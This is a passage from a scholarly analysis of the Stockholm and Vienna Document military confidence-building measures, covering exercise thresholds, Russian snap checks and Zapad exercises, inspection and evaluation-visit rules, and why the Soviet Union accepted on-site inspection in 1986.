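If the state counts the training as one exercise, it must invite every other participating State to observe, and it uses up one of the three exercises above 25,000 troops it is allowed that year. With one more soldier, the exercise would be the only one of its size allowed in three years. If the state counts the training as four exercises, it must notify the others but need not invite them to observe. If it counts five, it need not do either, provided each group also stays below the equipment thresholds. Five groups with 240 tanks each would have 1,200 tanks in total, well above the 900 at which the three-year limit applies to a single exercise.

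The other rules do little to prevent this. A notice must explain how an exercise relates to other notifiable exercises, so the four notices should refer to each other. The five smaller exercises, however, would not appear in any notice. The cap on simultaneous exercises applies only to those with more than 13,000 troops.

If one headquarters commands all five groups, they form a single exercise and the state has broken its commitment. But outsiders rarely see a headquarters' orders, so they have to infer a common command from timing, unit movements and perhaps intercepted communications, which a government may not want to make public. An inspection can establish that troops are present and roughly how many, but four inspectors with 48 hours in one area would struggle to prove who commands troops several hundred kilometres away.

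### Exercises without warning to the troops

Since 1986 the documents have exempted exercises called without warning to the troops from the 42-day notice rule. Armies use these exercises to test how quickly units can respond, and if the government had to announce one in advance, the troops would hear of it and the test would be worthless. The state must still notify the other states, but only when the troops begin the activity.

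The state also does not have to invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. After that, the normal observation rules apply for as long as the exercise remains above the observation threshold. A state can thus put a very large force into the field for three days without foreign observers, who still need time to travel after that.

The exemption for no-notice exercises may also extend to the caps on large exercises. The caps apply to activities "subject to prior notification", and the documents describe no-notice exercises as exceptions to prior notification. A government could therefore argue that the caps do not cover them, although this reading would defeat much of the caps' purpose.

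Russia began using no-notice exercises on a large scale in 2013, after Sergei Shoigu became defence minister. A snap check that July involved about 160,000 troops, according to Russian government figures. It was held mainly in Siberia and the Russian Far East, outside the zone of application, which ends at the Urals, so Russia would not have had to announce it even if it had planned the exercise months ahead. The United States and Canada likewise do not have to announce exercises on their own territory.

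On 26 February 2014, shortly before Russian soldiers without insignia seized government buildings in Crimea, President Putin ordered a check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. This time much of the activity took place inside the zone. The check continued until 3 March, so Russia could properly keep observers away only if no single exercise within it stayed above the observation threshold for more than 72 hours. Another check, in March 2015, grew to about 80,000 troops.

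Shakirov holds that Russia's snap checks met its formal commitments, but reports the Western view that holding so many violates the spirit of the document, if not its letter. His suggestion that Russia could make them more open without changing the rules seems right but incomplete. The exemption rests on the assumption that a snap exercise is an occasional test of readiness, but the checks of 2013 to 2015 gave Russia regular practice in assembling large forces with almost no warning to its neighbours, the kind of activity the 42-day rule was supposed to reveal.

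### The Zapad exercises

Russia and Belarus have held a joint exercise called *Zapad* (Russian for "west") every four years since 2009. For the one on 14–20 September 2017, they declared 12,700 troops (about 7,200 Belarusian and 5,500 Russian), about 250 tanks and about 200 artillery pieces. An exercise of this size required notice, but each figure was below the threshold for observers, and the troop total was below it by only 300.

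Western governments did not believe the total. A week before the exercise, the German defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, said that more than 100,000 troops would take part. Some analysts later estimated fewer, but still several times what Russia and Belarus had declared. The Russian Defence Ministry rejected von der Leyen's number and said the exercise was within the Vienna Document's limits. Belarus invited observers from seven nearby countries to the part on its territory. Both hosts also held shorter visitors' days, which NATO did not accept as a substitute for full observation.

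Much of the disagreement was about which troops to count. Other Russian forces, including the Northern Fleet, trained during the same weeks. Russia treated their activities as separate exercises, while many Western estimates included them in Zapad. The declared figure could therefore have been accurate for what Russia and Belarus called Zapad and still have left out most of the troops training for the same imagined war. Full observation of the declared part would not have settled the dispute, which was mainly about troops elsewhere.

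Shakirov reports that NATO officials accused Russia of deliberately keeping its exercises just under 13,000 troops and said it had not held any above the observation threshold since 1991. He considers such exercises formally compliant, as he does the snap checks, but thinks Russia could reassure its neighbours by opening one large exercise to full observation. International observers had attended NATO's Trident Juncture exercise in Norway in October 2018. Western governments have proposed lower thresholds, which would make it harder for a state to stay just below them but would not stop it from splitting an exercise into smaller ones.

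The next Zapad exercise, in September 2021, gave the Western side better evidence. Russia itself announced that about 200,000 troops would take part, while Belarus reported 12,800 on its territory, again just below the threshold. In February 2022 the two countries held another joint exercise in Belarus, Allied Resolve, and said it was too small to come under the Vienna Document's rules. NATO estimated that Russia had sent about 30,000 troops there. On 24 February some of them invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

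For Zapad 2025, held on 12–16 September, Belarus at first announced more than 13,000 troops, then roughly halved the number and moved the main activity away from its western border. It reported about 7,000 troops on its territory, including some 1,000 Russians, a total below even the threshold for notice. It still invited foreign observers, and its defence ministry said 23 countries sent representatives, including the United States, Turkey and Hungary. The invitation was a gesture of openness at a time when Russia had abandoned the Vienna Document. On the last day, President Putin said 100,000 troops had taken part across all the training grounds, so the exercise Belarus opened to observers involved at most about 7 per cent of them.

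## On-site checks: short-notice inspections and evaluation visits

Observers at an exercise see only what the host has decided to show them. In an inspection, the inspecting state chooses the area, which can be one where the host has announced no military activity. The host gets 36 hours' notice before the inspectors may enter the country. An evaluation visit covers a single unit, and the host gets several days' notice.

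### One inspection, hour by hour

The 1986 Stockholm Document, in the online archive CVCE's copy, has more than thirty paragraphs on inspection, with enough detail to trace the process hour by hour. Suppose that in 1988 a NATO government sees signs of a large, unannounced exercise in East Germany and sends an inspection request at 8 a.m. on a Monday.

The request gives the reasons for the inspection and the coordinates of the specified area, which may be no larger than an army-level exercise needs. An army here is a formation of several divisions. The request also states where the team would like to cross the border, how it will travel, where in the area it will begin, and whether it will work on the ground, from the air or both. All the other participating States receive a copy.

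East Germany has until 8 a.m. on Tuesday to answer, and it must accept unless its quota is used up. The other states also receive a copy of the answer, so they would all know about a refusal. East Germany must let the team in by 8 p.m. on Tuesday, 36 hours after the request. It picks a crossing point as close to the specified area as possible, and any country on the way must help the team pass through. The inspectors have diplomatic immunity, so East Germany cannot arrest them.

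The 48-hour inspection period begins when the team reaches the specified area, so the host cannot shorten it by driving the inspectors slowly from the border. If the journey takes four hours, they start at midnight on Tuesday and must finish by midnight on Thursday, 88 hours after the request.

A team has at most four inspectors and may split into two groups. Escorts from the host state stay with each group throughout. The inspectors use their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, but they talk to one another on the host's radios, so they have to assume that the host can listen. They may return to the same spot as often as they like within the 48 hours, which is useful because a battalion hidden in a wood on the first morning may be on the road the next day.

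Inspectors may also look at any foreign troops in the area. Four West German officers did so from 12 to 14 August 1988, when they inspected Soviet and East German forces south of Berlin. *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988), a short report by the East German state news agency ADN, lists some of the places they covered. Two of these, Teupitz and Grossenhain, are about 90 kilometres apart, so a team of four could have a large area to cover.

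Afterwards the inspecting state writes a report and sends it to every participating state "without delay". The host pays for food, lodging and the vehicles it provides. The visitors pay for their journey to and from the border, and for any vehicles or aircraft of their own.

### What the host can keep closed

Inspectors have a right to "access, entry and unobstructed survey" in the specified area, but under paragraph 74 they may not enter places that are normally closed or restricted, military and other defence installations, naval vessels, military vehicles or aircraft. An inspector can therefore count tanks in a field but cannot climb into them, and the host can refuse entry to a barracks where tanks are kept.

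A host could abuse these exceptions by declaring large parts of the area restricted when the team arrives. To prevent this, the document says that restricted areas should be as few and as small as possible. A state may not restrict land where a notifiable exercise could take place, though it may restrict certain installations there, and it may not use restricted areas to prevent the inspection of such an exercise. But the document appoints no one to rule on disputes. If an escort officer stops the car and calls the next valley a sensitive point, the inspectors can protest, photograph the roadblock and describe it in their report.

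Aircraft raised a different difficulty because the crew controls what the inspectors see. The inspecting state chooses an aeroplane, a helicopter or both, but the two governments must agree on the particular aircraft, which may belong to either side and must give the inspectors a continuous view of the ground. The inspectors choose the route, speed and altitude within the area. During the flight they may ask to leave the planned route to look at something, subject to air safety and the restricted areas. A host officer on board relays their directions to the crew.

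One inspector may check the navigation instruments and the crew's charts at any time, probably because a host crew could otherwise fly the team over the wrong area without anyone noticing. The document has no rule for cases where the governments cannot agree on an aircraft. A host might therefore limit the team to inspecting by road by refusing to agree on one, although it would still have to admit the team.

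An inspection prevented by *force majeure*, meaning events outside the parties' control such as a severe storm, does not count towards the quota, so the inspecting state can still inspect later. The Stockholm Document does not define the term or set up a body to judge whether an event qualifies. Governments later invoked *force majeure* to suspend visits during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### From stated doubts to visits without a reason

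Formally, the Stockholm rules allowed a state to request an inspection where compliance with the agreed measures was "in doubt", and required it to give its reasons. The danger was that the host would dispute those reasons, ask for evidence and prolong the correspondence until the troops had gone home.

Under paragraph 72, a dispute over the validity of the reasons for an inspection "will not prevent or delay" it. Even if the host's objection is justified, it must answer the request within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. It can decline only if it has already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the requesting state.

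The Stockholm Document, though only politically binding, was stricter about refusals than the CFE Treaty of 1990. The treaty also allowed challenge inspections, meaning inspections of places that the host had not declared as military sites. Koulik and Kokoski (1991) point out in *Verification of the CFE Treaty* that the host could refuse these, although it then had to offer suitable assurances. The treaty's inspectors were looking for hidden weapons, possibly inside buildings, so governments had more to protect. The Stockholm inspectors were looking for exercises in open country, and the host could already keep them out of its installations, which made it easier for governments to give up the right to refuse.

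The inspecting state still had to give reasons. A precise reason could reveal what its satellites or listening posts had picked up, while a vague one would look like harassment. Koulik and Kokoski discuss the same problem in arms control generally, and note that governments often want treaty provisions worded to protect the source or precision of their information. In practice, vague reasons were enough, because under paragraph 72 nobody could delay the inspection by challenging them.

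States later dropped the requirement altogether. Under the Vienna Document 2011, available on the OSCE's *Key documents* page, a state can request an inspection without expressing doubt about the host's compliance or giving a reason. The core of the procedure is otherwise much as it was in 1986. The host replies within 24 hours, and up to four inspectors can spend 48 hours in the area. The request must now arrive between 36 hours and five days before the team enters the country. The inspecting state may invite officers from other states to join its team, which lets smaller countries take part in inspections they might not organise alone. The report is now due within 14 days rather than "without delay". Inspectors may still bring cameras.

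In 1987 a government had to state its reasons for requesting an inspection, so a request was close to an accusation, and the government had to consider whether its suspicion was worth a quarrel. Governments no longer have to give a reason, so they can inspect a friendly country to train their officers or visit a neighbour every spring. This makes inspections more frequent and less tense, and the host's army gets used to receiving them. But routine visits count against the same small quota as urgent ones.

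### Three inspections a year

No state has to accept more than three inspections in a calendar year, or more than one from the same state. The limit does not depend on a state's size. Luxembourg and the Soviet Union, which had several million square kilometres inside the zone, each had to accept up to three inspections a year.

The quota protects hosts against harassment, but it also lets a host's allies use up its inspections and so shield it from its rivals. If Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland had each inspected a quiet district of the Soviet Union in January 1988, Moscow could have refused every Western request until the following January without breaking the rules. The limit of one inspection per inspecting state would not have prevented this, since the Soviet Union had six Warsaw Pact allies and needed only three. NATO's sixteen members could have done the same for one another.

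The negotiators dealt with this indirectly in Annex IV, a statement by the conference chairman attached to the document. In it, the participating States recall their right to join or stay out of alliances and to be neutral. They then promise not to use these rights to "circumvent the purposes of the system of inspection", and in particular the limit of three inspections a year. The annex does not forbid allies to inspect one another. It left the details to interpretative statements that governments would enter in the conference journal.

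The early record is consistent with the promise. All nine inspections up to April 1988 crossed the line between the blocs.

Annex IV deals with deliberate abuse, but routine inspections can also use up a quota. If three governments inspect the same country in the first half of a year, no inspections are left for the autumn, when Russia has held its Zapad exercises. A state that waits for a crisis may find the quota already used, which gives every state a reason to inspect early. Some neighbours have agreed on extra visits between themselves, and any host can voluntarily accept a fourth inspection, though a government with something to hide is unlikely to do so.

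### The first inspections

In August 1987 the United States carried out the first inspection, of Soviet forces near Minsk in what is now Belarus. SIPRI (1988), the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls it a challenge inspection. In September Britain inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise in East Germany.

The Eastern side also used its rights. On 26 April 1988 Ian Stewart, a British defence minister, gave Parliament a full count in a written answer (Hansard, 1988).

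| Inspecting state | Exercises inspected | Number by April 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | NATO | 3 |
| East Germany | NATO | 1 |
| United States | Warsaw Pact | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Warsaw Pact | 2 |
| **Total** | | **9** |

Stewart said that no evidence of non-compliance with the Stockholm agreement had been found, which covers the visit near Minsk and the eight others. This is encouraging, and a NATO government is unlikely to have said it as a favour to Moscow. But on his description, the inspectors had gone to exercises, where a host expects foreign attention and has usually completed its paperwork. Visiting a district where the host claimed that nothing was happening would have been a harder test.

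Governments used inspections sparingly, carrying out only nine in almost sixteen months. The quotas allowed up to 99 a year, because 33 of the 35 participating States, all except the United States and Canada, had territory in the zone. Over the same period, by Stewart's figures, the two alliances held 20 exercises large enough to require observers, and Finland had just become the first neutral or non-aligned country to host observers.

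### Evaluation visits

Inspections under the Stockholm Document could check whether a state was holding a large exercise, but not whether a regiment had the 90 tanks its government claimed. This hardly mattered until the 1990 Vienna Document, which introduced a yearly exchange of such figures and evaluation visits to check them.

An evaluation visit checks what a state has declared about one of its military formations or units. The visiting state picks the formation or unit from the host's declaration and, under the current rules, gives between five and seven days' notice. A small team then spends up to 12 hours there in a single working day. The commander briefs the team on the unit's personnel and on the major weapons and equipment it has reported, and the team can see that equipment in its normal peacetime place. The host may deny access to sensitive rooms and equipment. As with an inspection,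 the visiting state reports to all the other participating states within 14 days.

States must also allow visits to largely unmanned units, which exist mainly as stored vehicles and lists of reservists, while those units are temporarily staffed. This matters because calling up reservists is one of the slower and more visible preparations for war.

If a unit cannot receive a visit, perhaps because it is away from its base, the host state may declare it unavailable but must explain why and say for how long. A state may do this no more than five times in a calendar year, and for no more than 30 days altogether. Having both limits is sensible because a state could otherwise have closed a unit for a whole summer with a single refusal, or turned away many visits by declaring units unavailable for a day at a time.

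The weakness of the procedure is the five days' notice, which gives a commander time to borrow missing tanks from the next regiment or send undeclared ones away for repair. This takes some organisation and involves many soldiers who might talk, and satellites might detect the movement. It would still be much easier than hiding an exercise from an inspection team that arrives within 36 hours.

### How many evaluation visits a state must accept

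Unlike the inspection quota, the quota for evaluation visits grows with the size of a state's forces. A state accepts one visit a year for every 60 units, or part of 60, that it has reported, up to 15 visits. "Units" means brigades and regiments. The 1994 edition, reprinted in IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997), uses "formations" for larger bodies such as divisions and corps. It also requires each state to give its total number of units and the resulting quota in its yearly data, so other governments can check the calculation.

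A second rule prevents one country from using up another's whole quota. No state has to let the same country make more than a fifth of the visits in its quota, or more than one visit a year if its quota is below five.

| Units reported | Units divided by 60 | Visits accepted per year | Most from one state | Units visited per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.7% |
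| 61 | 1.02 | 2 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 250 | 4.17 | 5 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 16.67 | 15 | 3 | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that each visit goes to a different unit. With 1,000 units the formula would give 17 visits, which the cap reduces to 15. The cap matters only above 900 units, so it was designed with an army like the Soviet one in mind. A state with troops abroad inside the zone spreads its quota over the countries where they are based. The United States therefore has to accept visits to its units in Europe even though its own territory is outside the zone.

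At two per cent a year, an average unit would wait fifty years for a visit, but a cheating government has to worry about the chance that visitors reach any of the units with false entries. If 10 of a state's 250 units have false entries and visitors choose five units at random each year, they have about a 19 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the ten in a year, and about 87 per cent over ten years if the false entries stay in place. Real visitors would do better if they had intelligence about where to look, and worse if the host used the five days' notice well. A government therefore has fairly good odds of hiding something for one season, but not of hiding a second, undeclared army for a decade.

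### From rare challenges to routine visits

Britain's experience as a host in the 1990s shows how small a burden the system could be for a large military power. Hansard (1997) records one inspection and seven evaluation visits in the five years to March 1997, when the government listed them all for Parliament. The quota would have allowed about fifteen inspections in that time.

The one inspection took place from 1 to 4 March 1994, when Russian officers visited 3 Commando Brigade during Exercise Royal Dawn in Scotland. A brigade is normally well below the 9,000 troops that generally require notice, although a landing by 3,000 of its marines would also have required it. Russia was therefore using its right to inspect a force that might have been too small to require notice.

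Russia also made three of the seven evaluation visits, to brigades at Catterick, Tidworth and Shorncliffe. Sweden made three and Ukraine one. No NATO ally appears on the list, which suggests that allies were not using up Britain's quota. The list shows Sweden visiting the headquarters of the 2nd Division in York on both 7 and 22 June 1996, but a state does not have to accept two visits by the same country to the same formation in one year. Either Britain agreed to more than it had to, or the list records one visit twice.

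Russian inspectors returned to Scotland in 2015 to visit Joint Warrior, a large multinational exercise that Britain hosts, mainly at sea and in the air. The visit came a year after the annexation of Crimea, while Western governments were complaining about Russia's own snap exercises, and it shows that the procedure could still work between governments on very bad terms. The Vienna Document covers this kind of exercise poorly. Naval activity on its own needs no notice, and inspectors have no right to board warships, so the Russian officers could properly examine only the land part of the exercise.

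Descriptions of the Vienna Document often give an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year across the OSCE. These figures are best treated as a rough order of magnitude, because they usually appear without the years covered or the underlying count. They are at least possible. Excluding the United States and Canada, at most 55 of today's 57 participating States have territory in the zone. Three inspections each would make 165 a year, and 90 is a little over half of that.

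If the average is even roughly right, inspections have become much more frequent since 1987 and early 1988, when there were about seven a year. Part of the increase must come from the larger membership, but that accounts for less than a doubling. The rest comes from countries now carrying out inspections even when they suspect nothing. The total therefore gives little idea of how much checking takes place where it is most needed, and one well-timed visit to a tense border adds more to security than thirty inspections among countries that trust one another.

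### What four people can detect in 48 hours

Inspectors can search only a small part of Europe. Koulik and Kokoski put the area covered by the CFE Treaty, from the Atlantic to the Urals, at over six million square kilometres. A specified area of 90 by 50 kilometres, for example, would cover 4,500 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of that. Inspectors therefore need other information to know where to go, and in practice it comes from satellites, intercepted signals, attachés and newspapers. Paragraph 64 of the Stockholm Document acknowledges this by recognising a role for "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and similar equipment.

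Four inspectors can do quite a lot once they are in the right area. A helicopter flying at 150 kilometres an hour, with clear visibility for one kilometre on either side, sweeps 300 square kilometres in an hour and could cover all 4,500 in 15 hours. That is feasible in two summer days but not in two foggy December days. The Stockholm threshold of 300 tanks corresponds to about ten battalions of 30 tanks each. If the team splits into two pairs on the ground, each pair has to find and count five battalions, which would be demanding but possible in two days if the battalions stay where they are.

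Soldiers are harder to count. Inspectors can't count 13,000 people spread through woods and villages, so they have to identify the units present and multiply by their usual strength, or judge from the number of trucks and field kitchens. Such an estimate could easily be off by one or two thousand. Inspectors could tell a brigade from a division this way, but not 12,700 troops from 13,300, which is the distinction that matters when a host keeps its exercises just under a threshold.

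Koulik and Kokoski argue that errors of this kind matter less for conventional weapons than for nuclear missiles. Conventional weapons threaten a neighbour only in large numbers, so their verification can tolerate more uncertainty than that of nuclear missiles, where a few hidden weapons would matter. This is a good argument if the fear is an attack across the whole of Europe, as it was for the negotiators in Stockholm, but it is weaker for a small country next to a large one. Koulik and Kokoski also observe that after the Warsaw Pact broke up, the worry shifted to fairly small build-ups that might threaten a single state, which the CFE system was not designed to monitor well.

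The host can also use the 36 hours before the inspectors arrive to move troops out of the specified area. A column of armoured vehicles moving at 20 kilometres an hour can drive 90 kilometres in less than five hours, so the inspectors might find only churned-up fields and tyre tracks. But a moving division is easy to see from above, and leaving suddenly after a request for inspection would itself look suspicious. If the troops had been preparing an attack, scattering them would also have disrupted the preparations. SIPRI suggested in 1988 that governments should judge future constraints partly by whether measures such as inspection could disrupt a short-warning attack as well as prevent one.

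SIPRI thought that better satellites and the Stockholm measures had together made secret preparations for attack "virtually impossible". It also warned that the more openly armies operate, the more a government gains from deceiving observers, and this still holds. An inspection team that sees an ordinary exercise, correctly announced and with the right number of tanks, will truthfully report that it found nothing wrong, even if the same troops attack the following week.

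Inspection works best for answering a narrow factual question that other sources have left open. A satellite photograph may show 200 vehicles under camouflage nets without revealing whether they are tanks or trucks. Two officers with binoculars can tell which they are in ten minutes, and their report then goes to every government, including those without satellites. Koulik and Kokoski expected on-site inspection to become the main way of clearing up such ambiguities.

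How much a team notices also depends on practice. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the head of the American inspection agency, told an interviewer in 1990 that mock inspections had been the most useful training his teams did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The same is probably true for an officer who has two days to tell a regiment from a brigade in unfamiliar woods, under escort. Routine visits to friendly countries add little to either side's security, but they may justify some of their cost by giving inspectors that practice.

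## Why the Soviet Union accepted inspection, and what the non-treaty form contributed

Soviet leaders had refused for decades to let foreign inspectors onto their territory while their armies stayed as they were. Their delegation in Stockholm was still refusing in March 1986, five months before the Soviet Union accepted inspection. Most of the evidence points to causes other than the agreement's non-treaty form. If the form did explain the change, governments elsewhere might obtain intrusive inspections by copying it.

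### Why Moscow treated inspection as spying

The Soviet Union had not always opposed inspection. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two officials of its foreign ministry, found in *Verification* that a Soviet draft treaty of March 1928 had proposed on-site inspection where there was good reason to suspect a breach. At the time, the United States refused to tolerate inspection by foreigners.

The positions reversed after 1945, when the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons. It now held that inspection should accompany disarmament and be in proportion to it, because inspection without disarmament would only be a way to collect intelligence. In 1955 it rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" plan for mutual aerial photography, arguing that the pictures would help the United States aim its nuclear weapons. Kokeyev and Androsov admit that distrust became "a stable bias against on-site inspection".

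Confidence-building measures do not destroy any weapons, so on this principle they needed no inspection. States that had satellites could use them to watch the others. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, Moscow took this view when it negotiated the Helsinki measures of 1975. They add that those measures were vague and partly voluntary, which discouraged work on verification.

The Soviet military had a more practical objection. In Lundin's retelling, Marshal Ogarkov showed Grinevsky the map with arrows running into West Germany to explain why the Soviet Union could not accept compulsory notice of exercises or "any transparency or control". Ogarkov did not want to reveal Soviet plans to the enemy. His concern had some basis, since an inspector who counts tanks to check a notice also learns how the other army trains.

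NATO had asked for inspection in January 1984, and the United States made it a condition of any agreement. After a hearing in March 1986, Barry wrote to the congressional Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that inspection was the only means of verification open to all thirty-five states. The Soviet delegates argued that Gorbachev's recent offers of inspection applied only to disarmament, and that inspection was not "appropriate" for confidence-building measures. Barry expected them to give way because they wanted an agreement and wanted the conference to continue.

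### Resistance in the West and the neutral countries

Officers outside the Soviet Union also disliked inspection. Lundin recalls strong resistance from the military establishments of several countries. Neutral governments worried that the new measures would restrict their defensive preparations. Western commanders were uneasy about foreign officers watching reinforcements arrive in West Germany, and the United States refused to give notice of naval movements.

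Some Western diplomats were also prepared to settle for less. Kosaka found that a British compromise package of 17 June 1986 included concessions on inspection. Eight days later West Germany gave London its own draft, which offered stronger rules for observers instead of inspection. Barry later told Congress that allied unity had been a main reason for the West's success. But two of the most important allies were preparing a fallback on inspection, the demand he called essential, just as the Soviet leadership was about to concede.

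At a CSCE meeting in Bern in May 1986, the United States vetoed a document on family visits and other human contacts that its allies had been ready to accept. Barry thought the veto made his threats to walk away from Stockholm more credible. The allies evidently believed the threats, because in September the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, went to Washington and urged the Americans not to repeat Bern.

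### The argument in Moscow

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and replaced his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with Eduard Shevardnadze that summer. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience. According to Hotta's *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (2021), he drew more on his colleagues' views, which gave negotiators such as Grinevsky more freedom. In January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, but Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy carried on much as before.

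The General Staff had drafted that proposal under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the drafters thought the Americans were almost certain to refuse. They also cite Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, who believed that Gorbachev used the plan to "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts. Having publicly endorsed disarmament under strict control, the General Staff must have found it harder to argue that foreign inspectors were intolerable.

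On 26 June Gorbachev took the highly unusual step of inviting Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to discuss the Stockholm talks. At the meeting, Akhromeyev opposed inspection, but Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. Lundin writes that the leadership gave the military "harsh instructions" to accept inspection. Hotta likewise concludes that Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky overcame the opposition of the armed forces and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Hotta does not consider the nuclear accident at Chernobyl that April decisive.

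Akhromeyev announced the concession in Stockholm on 29 August. Gorbachev may have wanted the General Staff to commit itself publicly so that it could not easily disown inspection later, though this is a guess. The evidence about the June meeting is also weaker than the detailed accounts of it suggest. Kosaka worked mainly in British, French and American archives, and the best-known account from inside the Kremlin is the memoir that Grinevsky wrote with the American negotiator Lynn Hansen. Grinevsky had reason to emphasize his own role. However, Akhromeyev's appearance is on the public record and would be hard to explain without a decision by his superiors.

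### Bargaining over the terms

After the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspection, three weeks remained to settle the details. Its fear of spying was evident in its insistence that inspectors fly in the host's aircraft with the host's crew. NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes and proposed using aircraft from neutral countries. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), a news column of 2 September, quoted senior Western diplomats as saying that this dispute could prevent an agreement.

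On 17 September *The New York Times* reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak had damaged his position. He doubted he could have won the point anyway, because the Eastern side was planning to refuse to discuss it until time ran out. West Germany then came up with a deliberately vague formula: the two governments would choose the aircraft by mutual agreement. Barry evidently expected this to mean the host's aircraft in practice.

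The East wanted to limit how many inspections each state had to receive, while the West wanted to limit how many each state could request. With a limit of three, the Eastern formula meant that the seven Warsaw Pact members would receive at most 21 inspections a year. Under the Western formula, NATO's sixteen members could have requested 48. British and Soviet negotiators settled on the Eastern formula, but with a limit of three where the East had wanted one or two. Kokeyev and Androsov record that Italy, speaking for NATO, and Hungary, speaking for the Warsaw Pact, declared that allies would not inspect one another.

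### Why governments choose informal agreements

Scholars have offered several explanations of why governments leave important promises out of treaties, and each implies something different about Stockholm.

Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), argues that informal agreements are quicker to make and easier to change, attract less attention and avoid ratification. The Stockholm governments did avoid ratification, and they later revised the rules several times. Speed and low visibility explain their choice less well, since they negotiated for 32 months and, by Kosaka's account, more than 1,300 members of the press came to the opening.

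Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), distinguish between whether a rule is legally binding, how precise it is, and whether governments have given an outside body power to interpret it. Softer commitments are easier to make, particularly on national security, where governments guard their independence most closely. The theory therefore correctly predicts that Stockholm would produce precise rules with no legal force and no tribunal. This is only weak support for the theory, which would also have fitted a treaty, because Abbott and Snidal expect governments to choose hard law when cheating would be especially damaging, and few forms of cheating would do more damage than a surprise attack.

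Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth (how much it requires states to change their behavior) and from its arrangements for checking compliance. It argues that governments may trade one for another, so that insisting on a legally binding text produces shallower promises or weaker checks. Applied to Stockholm, this argument implies that states could accept strict inspection because the document was not a treaty, and that a treaty would have had weaker inspection.

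In *The Design of International Agreements* (2005), Andrew Guzman argues that when a state breaks an agreement, it loses reputation but nobody else gains what it has lost, unlike in a contract dispute, where one side pays the other. Legal status and monitoring both increase what the state loses by a breach. This discourages breaches but also increases the total loss when one happens anyway. A government that is unsure whether it will always comply may therefore prefer a weaker agreement.

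Guzman's argument fits the choice of a political document, but it also implies weak monitoring, and the Stockholm states agreed to strong monitoring. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that no enforcement measures would be available, so the United States wanted verification that would "exact a political price for non-compliance". He expected that if a state broke the rules, the others would suspend their own obligations. For the Americans, inspection partly replaced the legal force that the document lacked.

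### The same form without inspection, and inspection in a treaty

The Helsinki Final Act was also a political document, and it did not provide for inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, was legally binding and went much further than Stockholm, requiring both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

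| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political | Political | Treaty |
| Forces cut | None | None | A whole class of missiles |
| Short-notice inspections a state must accept | None | 3 a year | 20 a year at first |
| Notice before inspectors enter the country | – | 36 hours | 16 hours |
| Largest team | – | 4 | 10 |
| Entry to military bases | No | No | Yes, at listed sites |
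| Resident foreign inspectors | No | No | Up to 30 at one missile plant |

The Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections* describes how the INF system began. Each side could have 200 inspectors, 200 factory-gate monitors and 200 aircrew on separate approved lists. A team gave sixteen hours' notice of its arrival but could name the site it would visit later. The United States had prepared twenty teams for the first sixty days, when each side checked the other's declared missiles. The first team flew to Moscow on 1 July 1988, thirty days after the two leaders exchanged the ratification documents.

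The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 over thirteen years. The Soviet Union had to accept all of these from the United States alone, whereas under the Stockholm rules it could refuse a second American inspection in the same year. American inspectors also lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

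The INF rules were narrower in one respect, because inspectors could visit only sites listed in the treaty, while a Stockholm team could choose almost any stretch of open country. The limit was not a Soviet demand. In March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspection "anytime anywhere", which Savranskaya and Blanton say went well beyond what the Americans were then willing to accept. A year earlier, Soviet diplomats were still arguing that inspection was inappropriate for exercises.

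A political form is neither sufficient nor necessary for intrusive checks. The Final Act was politically binding but did not provide for them, and the INF Treaty provided for them in a legally binding form. These agreements also do not follow the trade-off that Raustiala describes, since the INF Treaty had both the deepest commitments and the strongest verification. However, they differ in more than form, so a trade-off might still exist among agreements that are otherwise alike. The INF Treaty had two parties rather than thirty-five, and it dealt with missiles, which are easier to list and count than soldiers on exercise.

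The Madrid mandate established in September 1983 that the measures agreed at Stockholm would be politically binding. The Soviet Union knew this when the Stockholm conference opened, yet it rejected inspection for more than two and a half years. The non-treaty form therefore cannot explain why the Soviet position changed in 1986.

### Other explanations for the Soviet decision

Gorbachev's change of policy best explains the timing. It came after he had replaced the foreign minister and heard the argument in the Politburo. Soon afterwards, in April 1987, he and Shevardnadze agreed to include the new SS-23 missile in the INF Treaty, although the Soviet military strongly opposed it. Savranskaya and Blanton found that the two men kept Akhromeyev out of the discussion until they had made the concession. Gorbachev was thus willing to overrule his generals whether an agreement was politically or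 legally binding.

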